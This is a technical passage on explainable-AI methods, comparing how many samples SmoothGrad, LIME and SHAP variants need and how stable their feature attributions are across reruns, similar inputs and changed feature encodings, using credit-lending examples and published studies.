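The equivalence between C-LIME and SmoothGrad doesn't extend to the standard LIME library. For f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5·x₁ + x₂² + x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), C-LIME and SmoothGrad both have expected scores of (2.5, 3.0), whereas LIME with on/off parts gives (2.17, 1.67). The library's default ridge penalty is enough on its own to make the scores differ. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty of size λ changes Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the noise covariance, to (Σ + λI)⁻¹. With equal noise on every feature, this shrinks all the scores by the same proportion and leaves their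 order unchanged.

### Bounds for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Two methods with the same expected answer can still approach it at different speeds. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues state that the following number of gradients is enough:

n ≥ C · (G/ε)² · ln(d/δ)

For C-LIME, they prove that this number of perturbations is enough:

n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

In both formulas, d is the number of features, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the probability of a larger one. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and expected lists of scores. G is an upper limit on the gradient, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input as a vector. The C-LIME bound also assumes that the model's output lies between −1 and 1. C is a constant that the proofs leave unspecified, and it may differ between the two formulas.

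For a model with 15 features, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, ln(d/δ) is ln(300), or about 5.7. If G, σ, ‖x‖ and both constants are 1, SmoothGrad needs 100 × 5.7 = 570 gradients. The smallest of the four terms for C-LIME is 0.1, so it needs 15 × 5.7 / 0.01, or about 8,600 perturbations. The other rows of the table change one setting at a time:

| Setting | SmoothGrad gradients | C-LIME perturbations |
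|---|---|---|
| As above | 570 | 8,600 |
| Error of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 2,300 | 34,000 |
| Failure probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05 | 800 | 12,000 |
| Noise σ of 0.1 instead of 1 | 570 | 8.6 billion |

Greater accuracy is expensive, while greater confidence is cheap. The absolute numbers mean little, because nobody knows the constants.

The 15-fold gap between the methods is also weak evidence that SmoothGrad needs fewer evaluations. Agarwal and colleagues' printed proof of the SmoothGrad bound limits the error in each feature to ε/√d, so that the combined error stays below ε. That step requires d times as many gradients as their formula gives, bringing the total back to about 8,600. The formula still holds if G limits the length of the whole gradient, but the advantage disappears if G only limits each of the gradient's 15 entries separately.

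A better reason to expect SmoothGrad to need fewer copies is that a gradient contains one number for every feature, whereas an output is a single number. If the model is exactly linear, one gradient gives the correct scores, but C-LIME needs at least d + 1 copies to fit an intercept and a weight for each of the d features.

The two-feature example shows the same difference for a curved model. Suppose both methods use the copies (1.2, 0.9), (0.9, 1.3) and (0.9, 0.8). The outputs are 3.69, 4.21 and 2.71, and C-LIME fits a plane through these three points, with slopes of 2.27 and 3.0. SmoothGrad averages the three gradients and gets exactly (2.5, 3.0), partly because the copies happen to be centred on (1, 1). With 100 copies and a noise level of σ = 0.5, the standard errors of the two scores would be about 0.05 and 0.11 for SmoothGrad, and 0.11 and 0.18 for C-LIME. To match SmoothGrad, C-LIME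 would need five times as many copies for x₁ and 2.6 times as many for x₂. However, a gradient usually takes a few times as long to calculate as an output, so with only two features SmoothGrad saves little time.

### About 100 perturbations in practice

Agarwal and colleagues tested the theorem on three datasets: 1,000 simulated points with two features, 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features and a record of bankruptcy, and 12,330 visits to online shops with 11 features. They trained a small neural network with ten nodes per hidden layer on each dataset. For every test input they calculated a C-LIME and a SmoothGrad explanation with σ = 1, added up the differences between the scores, and averaged the totals over the test set. The two methods agreed on all three datasets with only about 100 perturbations.

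This is far below both bounds, which also get the effect of σ wrong. According to the C-LIME formula, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 should increase the number of perturbations from thousands to billions, but in the bankruptcy experiment, smaller noise made the methods agree after fewer perturbations. The two-feature example shows the same pattern. Both methods' errors are proportional to σ in that example because a curved function is almost straight over a short distance.

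Agarwal and colleagues suspect the cause is their proof technique, which relies on worst-case bounds for quantities such as the inverse of a sampled covariance matrix. They split the error into four terms, bound each one separately and multiply the bounds, but in practice the four terms are unlikely to all be at their worst together. The dependence on ‖x‖ also seems to come from the proof, which analyses a fit without an intercept. With an intercept, the slopes don't depend on where the zero of each feature lies.

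The experiment suggests that sampling error is manageable for small, smooth networks with a dozen or so numerical features. It doesn't support a general rule of 100 perturbations, because the researchers discarded all categorical features and agreement came more slowly for a less accurate network (86% instead of 96%). The experiment also tested C-LIME, so it doesn't show that 100 copies would be enough for LIME with quartiles or words. It does suggest that Captum's default of five noisy copies is low. By the square-root rule, five copies give about three times the random error of the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

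### Coalitions and KernelSHAP

Computing exact SHAP values for a given background dataset requires evaluating all 2ᵈ coalitions (subsets) of d features, or about 8.4 million for the 23 features of the FICO dataset. Each coalition requires one model run per background row, because each row fills in the absent features with its own values. By default, the library limits the number of coalitions to 2,048 plus two per feature, so one explanation with 23 features and 100 background rows takes about 209,000 model runs.

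KernelSHAP's default number of evaluations is enough to try every coalition of up to 11 features. With more features it has to sample coalitions, and Covert and Lee (2020) examined the resulting error in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times and compared the results with near-exact SHAP values. Almost all of the error was variance (scatter from run to run) rather than bias (a consistent error in one direction), so averaging many runs would give values close to the exact ones.

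Covert and Lee could not prove that KernelSHAP is unbiased, so they built a version that provably is. Its variance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions, and the original appears to follow the same rule. They still recommend the original, because its bias is negligible and its variance is lower. The 1/n rule lets a program estimate the remaining error while it runs and stop once the error is small enough. This is more sensible than fixing the number of coalitions in advance, since some predictions need many more than others.

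They also proposed paired sampling, in which the program uses each coalition it draws along with its complement, the features that the coalition leaves out. For the loan model, it would pair the debt ratio with the other three features together. Each feature is then present in exactly half of the sampled coalitions, and the scores vary less for the same number of coalitions.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, change the probability of drawing each coalition. KernelSHAP most often draws very small and very large coalitions. With 23 features, it draws a coalition of one feature about 14% of the time and a coalition of eleven about 2% of the time. Musco and Witter call this weighting heuristic and instead use leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of data matters to a regression. Computing these scores normally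 requires every row, which here means all 2ᵈ coalitions. But they proved that in this regression all coalitions of the same size have the same score, and that the scores for each size add up to the same total. Their program therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size.

The method, Leverage SHAP, has a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the squared error of its regression is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, and the number of coalitions grows in proportion to

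d·ln(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

For 15 features, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, this comes to about 3,100 of the 32,768 coalitions. The figure isn't comparable with the 570 and 8,600 above, because here ε limits the error in the regression's fit rather than in the scores. This implies a limit on the error only for the scores taken together, and it doesn't guarantee the order of two features with similar scores. Increasing the confidence also adds more evaluations here than in the earlier bounds, because δ appears outside the logarithm.

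In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which already uses paired sampling. They gave the first accuracy guarantee for a limited number of samples, and they note that Chen and colleagues later gave one for KernelSHAP too.

TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so a bank with a tree model can use it to eliminate variation between runs. With the interventional version, the bank only has to keep the same background rows.

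### Different background rows, different top feature

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary between reruns under settings they consider realistic. They explained predictions from three types of tree-based model and two types of neural network on four datasets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit, Diabetes and ACS Income. For each input, they kept the model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new set of 100 background rows. They then compared all ten pairs of runs and counted how often the two runs in a pair disagreed.

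For one of the neural networks, the FT-Transformer, they report how often the most important feature changed:

| Dataset | Features | Test inputs | Run pairs with different top features | Inputs whose top feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the first two datasets, the feature with the highest average score ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70.2% of runs. A lender that used this model and ran SHAP once per applicant would often name a main reason that would change on a second run.

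German Credit also includes an applicant whose explanations varied far more than the dataset's average suggests. The network gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run ranked the loan amount, her existing loans and the length of the loan highest, while another ranked her savings, current account and credit history highest. Over the five runs, the score for existing loans ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from second to eleventh. A confident prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. But this case is unusual, since for the median applicant in this dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

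Better sampling of coalitions could not have fixed the result on Give Me Some Credit. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, the number the researchers allowed, so KernelSHAP could evaluate them all. The variation probably came from changing the background rows. Leverage SHAP can't reduce it, because its guarantee is for a fixed background. However, Hwang and colleagues caution that their design doesn't separate every source of randomness.

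A larger background makes the explanations more repeatable but slower to compute. With 1,600 rows instead of 100, the share of run pairs that disagreed on the top three features fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, which has only 313 training rows, the disagreement disappeared when the researchers used all of them. Explaining the 9,000 test inputs once, with 100 rows and all 1,024 coalitions, required more than 900 million model runs and took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds per applicant. If the time grows in proportion to the background, 1,600 rows would take 16 days.

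A common measure of stability, the straight-line distance between the scores from two runs, would have missed all this. Suppose one run gives the debt ratio 0.031 and late payments 0.029, and the next run swaps the two scores. The distance is only 0.003, but the main reason for the refusal has changed. Hwang and colleagues think this happened often on Give Me Some Credit, where many features have small, similar scores. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is the imbalance in that dataset, where only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind with their payments.

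The researchers counted a distance as large if it exceeded the distance expected when a total score of 0.4 is divided among the features partly at random. For ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.12, more than 40 times the distance in the example. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold, so SHAP looked stable on every dataset by this measure. Their threshold for the top three features is much stricter, because replacing a single feature exceeds it. The contrast between 0% and 49% is therefore partly due to the different thresholds, but the 42.9% is a plain count that doesn't depend on any threshold.

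Whether a change of order matters depends on how people use the explanation. A developer who sees both sets of scores would correctly conclude that the two features are about equally important. A creditor who must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal may have to leave one of them out, and which one the applicant is told would then depend on chance.

### SHAP and LIME over 50 runs

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a feature ranking a user can trust the order. They ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets (diabetes, heart disease, mobile phone prices and customers who leave a company) to get a distribution of scores for each feature. They counted how many of the top features had distributions that hardly overlapped, and called this number k.

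For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input in the diabetes and customer datasets, 96% of inputs in the phone price dataset and 74% in the heart disease dataset. The results were similar for three other kinds of model. On the diabetes and customer datasets, SHAP's scores were the same in all 50 runs except for tiny numerical differences.

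This seems to contradict the results for Give Me Some Credit, but the two studies varied different things. Conti and colleagues used one background dataset for both methods, and its rows very likely stayed the same between runs, because SHAP repeated its scores so exactly. Hwang and colleagues drew new rows each time. The studies suggest that SHAP is more repeatable than LIME once the user has chosen a background, but that the choice of background can greatly affect SHAP's scores.

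The measure k also helps determine how many samples a ranking needs. Conti and colleagues require a separation of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, their averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In the imaginary explanation of the loan refusal, the scores of the debt ratio and late payments were 0.05 apart, and those of the two positive features only 0.01. If all the scores vary equally, confirming the order of the second pair takes 25 times as many samples as confirming the first, because the gap is one-fifth as large. If two features are exactly tied, no number of samples will settle their order.

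A high k is not evidence that a method is faithful. Conti and colleagues point out that a method whose scores converge to arbitrary but distinct numbers would get the highest possible k.

### Remedies for sampling error

The simplest remedy is to run the method several times and report the spread. Hwang and colleagues recommend giving each feature's median score, its range of scores and ranks, and how often it reached the top three. For the applicant with the 94% risk, such a report would show that no feature was reliably among the top three. Running the method five times requires five times as many model evaluations, but the average of the runs is also more accurate than any one of them. Conti and colleagues found that their results changed little with the number of runs, except that using only five slightly overestimated stability on the phone dataset. A handful of reruns should therefore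 be enough to reveal serious instability.

Slack and colleagues developed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that give each score a credible interval, a range in which it probably lies. A user can see from a wide range that the sample was too small. However, Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation of this approach did not address disagreement about ranks. If the ranges for the debt ratio and late payments overlap, the bank still has to decide which one to name first.

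Other remedies target the ranking itself. S-LIME, a stabilised variant of LIME by Zhou, Hooker and Wang, keeps adding perturbations until a statistical test indicates that another run would select the same features. Goldwasser and Hooker apply similar tests to SHAP and LIME to identify the top features with a chosen probability of being right. A guarantee about the ranking suits lending better than an interval does, because it covers the list that the applicant receives. Features with nearly equal scores still take many model evaluations to separate, so these methods need a run-time limit and a way to report that they could not separate two features.

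Summarising the background data is a more questionable way to make SHAP repeatable. Users can replace the training rows with a small number of typical ones, found with the clustering method k-means, so that SHAP values are calculated against a slightly different background. This greatly reduced the variation between runs in Hwang and colleagues' tests. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those for the full training background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly chosen rows. Someone who checked only the variation between runs would therefore prefer k-means to random sampling, even though its results were further from those for the full background.

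All of these remedies reduce or reveal random error for a given neighbourhood or background. With them, any of the three methods can give a repeatable answer, at least when the input has few features and the important scores are well apart. Variation between runs is therefore a poor reason to reject the methods altogether, though it makes relying on a single run unwise.

### Hundreds of features and language models

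The number of evaluations is much harder to keep down when there are hundreds of features. Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features and allowed 1,024 coalitions, fewer than four per feature. The most important feature differed in 34–38% of pairs of runs, and the top three differed in 78–84%. Each run gave non-zero scores to only ten features, and which ten varied widely. This dataset was different from the others, so the number of features may not be the only cause of the variation.

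Records of business processes can be longer still. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) explains predictions about sequences of up to 1,800 events, such as the steps in a patient's treatment. The paper reports that its method, which searches for the events that caused a prediction, is generally more stable than LIME and SHAP. The method considers only sequences that the process could produce, so it avoids many of the unrealistic inputs that come from removing events one by one.

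Language models often have many input features and are slow to run. If each token of a 1,000-token prompt is a feature, KernelSHAP's default allows 4,048 coalitions, or about four per token. If the program replaces missing tokens with a blank, each coalition takes one run of the model. At a tenth of a second per run, an explanation would take almost seven minutes and would probably still vary noticeably between repeats. LIME's default of 5,000 copies for texts would take over eight minutes. The leading term in Leverage SHAP's guarantee, d·ln(d/δ), is about 9,900 coalitions for a failure probability of 0.05, before adding the term that depends on ε.

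SmoothGrad usually uses 50 noisy copies of the input, however long the prompt is, and each gradient covers every token at once. It therefore needs much less computation, although 50 copies were enough for photographs and may not be enough for a language model. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't provide the gradients SmoothGrad needs.

Grouping tokens, as LIME groups pixels into superpixels, reduces the number of evaluations that LIME and SHAP need. If the prompt has 40 sentences and each is one feature, d·ln(d/δ) falls from 9,900 to about 270. If it has ten paragraphs, KernelSHAP can try all 1,024 coalitions in under two minutes, and the scores will be the same every time, provided the program uses the model's probabilities and not a randomly generated answer. The user then learns which paragraph mattered, but not which words in it.

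## Do similar inputs get similar explanations?

Even if a bank removed all random variation between runs, it could still give two nearly identical applicants different reasons for a refusal. Either the model treats them differently or the explanation method causes the difference, and measures of input stability usually can't distinguish between the two.

### The Lipschitz measure

The most common measure comes from calculus. An explanation method is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

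‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. L limits how fast the scores can change. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the scores by at most 0.2.

Nobody can check every pair of inputs to a complex model, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local estimate. A program makes several slightly altered copies of one input, explains each copy, and keeps the largest ratio:

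Lip(x) = max over k of ‖e(x) − e(xₖ)‖ / ‖x − xₖ‖

They argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and found that common methods did badly by this standard. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* reports that in their tests on images, gradient-based methods were much more stable than LIME and SHAP.

Some of that gap may come from what the scores measure. For the scorecard that subtracts ten points for each late payment, the gradient is the same for every applicant, so a gradient method has a Lipschitz value of 0. The SHAP score falls by 10 with each additional late payment, so SHAP has a Lipschitz value of 10, although it describes the scorecard just as correctly.

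On a curved model, the difference between SmoothGrad and SHAP can almost disappear. For f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5·x₁ + x₂² + x₁·x₂, moving from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) changes SmoothGrad's expected scores from (2.5, 3.0) to (2.6, 3.2). SHAP's scores, with a background of (0, 0), change from (2.0, 1.5) to (2.05, 1.76). The ratio of the change in scores to the change in input is about 2.2 for SmoothGrad and 2.6 for SHAP.

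The Lipschitz value also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten multiplies the value by ten. Partly for this reason, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* replaces it with a measure between 0 and 1 that can be compared across methods, datasets and models.

### A guarantee for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the expected explanations of SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which are identical for the same normally distributed noise, are Lipschitz. They assume that the length of the model's gradient never exceeds M and that each feature gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. Their stated limit is

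L = M / (2σ)

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an input. If the input moves by much less than σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the old and new copies cover almost the same region, so the two averages can't be far apart. With a smaller σ, the same movement leaves less overlap, so the explanation can change more. The number of features doesn't affect the limit on this change.

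The proportionality to M/σ is correct, but the constant ½ is too small. A counterexample is the one-feature model f(x) = M·|x|, whose gradient is −M below zero and +M above it. SmoothGrad averages these two values according to how many noisy copies fall on each side:

SmoothGrad(x) = M · (2Φ(x/σ) − 1)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At x = 0, this function has a slope of √(2/π)·M/σ, or about 0.80·M/σ. If M and σ are both 1, moving the input from 0 to 0.1 raises the score from 0 to 0.08, but the stated limit allows a change of only 0.05.

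The proof mistakenly treats the total absolute difference between the two clouds' densities as the "total variation distance". The next step uses Pinsker's inequality, which applies to half that total. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives L = M/σ, which is safe but slightly larger than necessary. The averaged gradient changes fastest when the gradient is +M on one side of the input and −M on the other, as in the counterexample, so 0.80·M/σ is the smallest limit that works for every model. The published constant holds for a one-feature model whose gradient never changes sign, because the gradient then varies over a range of M instead of 2M, which lowers the limit to 0.40·M/σ.

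With the corrected constant, moving the input by a tenth of σ changes the scores by at most 8% of M, the steepest gradient anywhere in the model. This bound is guaranteed, but if the model is steep for a few unusual applicants and nearly flat around this one, 8% of M could be larger than her entire explanation.

The gradient limit does not apply to decision trees, because their outputs jump, but C-LIME is still fairly well behaved on them. If the output jumps by 1 at x = 0, the expected C-LIME score is 0.40/σ at the jump and falls smoothly to 0.24/σ at a distance of σ. However, the expected score can change by up to about 0.24/σ² per unit of x, so dividing σ by 10 makes the scores up to 100 times as sensitive to changes in x.

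The standard LIME library doesn't guarantee similar explanations for similar inputs because it divides numerical features into quartiles. Suppose a quartile boundary lies at a debt ratio of 0.35. LIME's score describes the effect of being in the quartile below the boundary for an applicant at 0.349, and in the quartile above it for an applicant at 0.351. The two scores could differ greatly even if the model gives both applicants the same output.

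Agarwal and colleagues also tested stability on their three datasets. For each test input, they drew ten neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, and explained them all with σ = 1. They recorded the largest total change in the scores among the ten neighbours and averaged it over the test set. This average approached zero for both methods as the number of copies increased. SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 copies and came closer to zero than C-LIME.

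They interpret this as evidence that SmoothGrad is more robust when the number of copies is limited. Since the two methods have the same expected explanation, the difference between them must be sampling error. The experiment therefore gives another reason to prefer SmoothGrad when computation is limited, but no reason to think that its expected explanation is more stable.

### The price of a larger σ

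A user can always make SmoothGrad or C-LIME more stable by increasing σ, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood. Suppose one feature is the change in an applicant's income since last year, measured in standard deviations, and the model's predicted risk rises with |x|. Large changes in either direction count against the applicant. For someone at x = 0.5, the true gradient is M, meaning that a further rise in income would increase her predicted risk. SmoothGrad gives these scores:

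| Noise σ | Score at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00·M |
| 1 | 0.38·M |
| 2 | 0.20·M |

With σ = 2, nearly as many noisy copies have falling incomes as rising ones, so their gradients mostly cancel out. The explanation is very stable, but it makes a feature with a strong effect look unimportant. With an even larger σ, the score would approach zero for every applicant.

Agarwal and colleagues used σ = 1 in their main experiment, which is wide because they scaled the features of the two real datasets to a standard deviation of 1. The noisy copies of one company were therefore about as spread out as the companies in the dataset. With that much noise, the explanations of two inputs 0.1 apart in each feature could not differ much. However, they also tried σ = 0.1 and σ ≈ 0.3 on the bankruptcy data, and the explanations became stable after fewer copies. Their small network was probably smooth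 enough that its explanations would have been stable with little averaging. With a network that has sharper bends, users would have to choose between a stable explanation and a local one.

### Opposite results for LIME and SHAP

Two recent comparisons of LIME and SHAP on tabular data put them in opposite orders.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, took data on telecoms customers, German loan applicants and employees who might resign. They trained four types of tree-based model on each dataset and explained 100 test cases per model. For each case, they made 20 neighbours by adding noise of about 3% to every numerical value, roughly the size of a rounding error or a reporting delay. Their stability score is

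1 − (average change in the scores) / (size of the original scores)

Both quantities are weighted sums in which the most important feature counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. In the loan example, if the debt ratio and late payments swapped their scores of −0.14 and −0.09 in every neighbour, the stability score would be about 0.63.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, compared LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT on a neural network for each of five datasets. DeepLIFT attributes the difference between a network's output and a reference output to the input features. The researchers created realistic neighbours of each input by moving it slightly towards another typical case in the data, and discarded neighbours with a different predicted class. Their score is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and those of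 the neighbours, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation.

| Study | Dataset | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Văduva and colleagues (average of four models) | Telecoms customers | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| | German loans | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| | Employees | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Vascotto and colleagues (one neural network) | Adult (income) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| | Bank | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| | HELOC | 0.09 | 0.23 |
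| | Cancer | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| | White wine | 0.36 | 0.54 |

SHAP scored higher than LIME for all 12 combinations of model and dataset in the first study, and lower on all five datasets in the second. DeepLIFT scored between 0.79 and 0.98 in the second study, far above both SHAP and LIME. The two studies' scales measure different things, so only the order within each study is meaningful.

The version of SHAP may explain much of the reversal. Văduva and colleagues used TreeSHAP, which has no sampling error, while LIME drew random copies for every explanation. If they kept LIME's default quartiles, noise of 3% would usually leave a value in the same quartile, and most of the change in LIME's scores would come from rerunning it. TreeSHAP can't explain a neural network, so Vascotto and colleagues must have used another version of SHAP, probably one that samples coalitions. They don't state their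 settings for LIME or SHAP. Neither study compares the change in explanations between neighbouring inputs with the change from rerunning the method on the same input, so neither measures input stability separately from rerun variation.

The stability of explanations also depends on the model. Văduva and colleagues found that SHAP explanations were most stable for random forests, with an average score of 0.93, and least stable for XGBoost, at 0.85. For random forests, explanation stability was closely related to prediction stability (a rank correlation of 0.72), which suggests that much of the score measures the smoothness of the model. The correlation was only 0.33 to 0.44 for the other three types of model. Training can have a larger effect than the choice of model. When the researchers added synthetic examples of employees who resigned, LightGBM's accuracy rose from 0.864 to 0.874, but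 the stability of its SHAP explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.70.

They also calculated a Lipschitz-based score, again between 0 and 1, which differed much more between models, at 0.84 for random forests and 0.16 for XGBoost. They attribute this to unimportant features with volatile scores, which dominate a worst-case measure. Another cause could be that SHAP's default units are probabilities for random forests but log-odds for XGBoost. A given change in probability is at least four times as large in log-odds, so if the researchers kept the defaults, this alone would make XGBoost look less stable on the Lipschitz measure.

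### Changing how a feature is recorded

Two inputs can also be similar because they describe the same person in different ways. A bank might record an applicant's age as 40 or as "under 42". Data teams make such choices for convenience, without the applicant knowing.

*SHAP-based Explanations Are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that common choices about how to represent features, such as grouping ages, can substantially change SHAP scores even if the trained model stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) examined whether LIME has the same problem and whether the changes are larger than the variation between reruns.

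Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. He then kept the model fixed and replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of an age group. He used 3, 5 or 10 groups, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three groups of equal width, everyone under about 41 got an age of 29.2. He explained the same 120 predictions in every condition with KernelSHAP and LIME, and turned off LIME's grouping by quartile so that it would not group the ages again.

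He then divided the typical change in the score for age by the change from simply rerunning the same method on the original data. A ratio above 1 means that grouping had a larger effect than chance:

| Age groups | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
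| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's change exceeded its rerun variation in all six conditions, and LIME's did in only two. The ratio of 59 is so large mainly because SHAP's rerun variation was so small. In that condition, the score for age typically changed by 0.02, or two percentage points of probability. With ten groups, the score changed by about 0.001, which is too small to matter to someone reading the explanation.

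The order of the features barely changed. The median rank correlation between explanations before and after grouping was at least 0.979 for both methods, and for the typical person the three most important features stayed the same in every condition. LIME's ranking changed more when Patel reran it on unchanged data than it did after grouping. A lender who reports only the main reasons would therefore have noticed no change, but one who told applicants how much their age counted might have given them a noticeably different number.

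These correlations also cast doubt on the very low SHAP scores in the earlier comparison. Vascotto and colleagues reported an average rank correlation of 0.14 between neighbours on the same census dataset. Patel changed people's ages by more than six years on average in the coarsest conditions, and the correlation stayed close to 1. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Patel explained a random forest rather than a neural network and altered only one feature, but his shows that SHAP's rankings aren't always so fragile.

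Patel studied one feature of one dataset with one type of model, and the sizes of these effects may differ for other features, datasets and models. He also points out that grouping ages does more than relabel them. For KernelSHAP, he proves that explaining the frozen model with grouped ages gives exactly the same scores as explaining the original model for a person of the group's age, with the background ages grouped too. Grouping changed a 40-year-old's age to 29 in the model's input, so a change in the score for age was justified.

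The predictions changed much less than the explanations. Grouping altered the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of people and had almost no effect on the model's overall accuracy. For 45% to 94% of people, the predicted class stayed the same but the change in their SHAP score for age was larger than 95% of the differences between reruns. A developer who checked only accuracy after changing the data would miss this. LIME's measure of fit, R², would not have helped either, since its median stayed at about 0.54 throughout.

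### Why a noisier method can look less sensitive

Patel's ratio divides by rerun variation, so a noisy method gets a lower ratio for the same response. As a share of the total scores, LIME's rerun variation was about five times SHAP's, so its lower ratio may not mean that it copes better with changes in the data.

The methods also used unequal amounts of computation. KernelSHAP ran the model 60,000 times per explanation (1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each), while LIME ran it 5,000 times. If LIME made 60,000 copies instead, its random error should fall by a factor of about 3.5. Measured as a share of the total scores, LIME's response exceeded its rerun variation in only one of the six conditions, but it would do so in four with the smaller error.

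LIME's response could be only 6% of its rerun variation because Patel used the same random draws before and after grouping, which cancels most of the sampling error, but different draws to measure rerun variation. An effect with a low ratio can still exist, but a user comparing two separate LIME runs could not detect it.

SHAP's response was also 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's in absolute terms, again as a share of the total scores. Noise can't explain all of the difference between the methods, because random error tends to make a measured change look larger and so should have inflated LIME's response.

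A better explanation is that the two scores measure different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year of age adds 0.01 to the predicted probability and the average age is 39 both before and after grouping. A 40-year-old has a SHAP score of 0.01 × (40 − 39) = +0.01. If grouping changes his age to 29.2, his score becomes 0.01 × (29.2 − 39), or about −0.10. SHAP scores must reflect this drop in the model's output because of local accuracy. LIME, with its quartiles turned off, fits a straight line through many ages. Grouping turns the model's steady rise into steps, but a line fitted through them still rises by about 0.01 per year.

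The data fit this account. For SHAP, the change in the score for age correlated with the change in the predicted probability (0.42 to 0.76), while for LIME the two were almost unrelated. Patel considers both this explanation and the smoothing of the staircase plausible, but his experiment can't distinguish between them. He suggests repeating it with narrower neighbourhoods for LIME. If LIME's apparent stability comes from fitting a line across several steps, that stability should disappear once the neighbourhood is narrower than an age group.

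### Should explanations be stable?

Agarwal and colleagues want nearby inputs with similar labels to have similar explanations. Văduva and colleagues argue more practically that a manager who receives inconsistent explanations will distrust the system, whether the model or the explanation method caused the inconsistency. This is a reasonable view for a warning system. If the reasons a bank gives an applicant would change when it rounded her income differently, she should not rely on them, whatever the cause.

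Stability doesn't work as a way to rank explanation methods because, as Patel notes, a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable.

An explanation should also change where the model's behaviour changes. If the bank's model sharply lowers its output above a debt ratio of 0.40, identical explanations for applicants at 0.39 and 0.41 would hide the cut-off, which is probably what the refused applicant most needs to know. A developer would also want to see the cut-off because it may be a flaw in the model.

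To allow for this, stability tests often compare only inputs with the same predicted class, as Vascotto and colleagues do. That removes the clearest cases, but a predicted probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the class. Even when the outputs are identical, the model may behave differently around each input. With f(x) = M·|x|, the inputs −0.1 and 0.1 have the same output, but increasing x lowers the output at the first and raises it at the second, so the correct gradients are −M and +M. A stability test would rate these gradients below heavily smoothed scores close to zero, which are wrong for both inputs.

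All of these tests concern accidental changes, and someone with a motive can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

A low stability score is therefore most useful as a reason to look more closely at the model. If two similar applicants get different explanations, the bank can first rerun the method on each of them to rule out sampling error. If the difference remains, the bank can change one applicant's data into the other's in small steps and record the model's output at each step. A jump or sharp bend in the outputs would suggest that the model treats the two applicants differently and that the difference between the explanations may be accurate. If the outputs lie on a straight line, the explanation method is more likely the cause, unless the method is SHAP and its scores differ only as much as the applicants' feature values would account for. The check takes a few dozen model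 runs, far fewer than a single LIME explanation.

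## Why do the three methods disagree about the same prediction?

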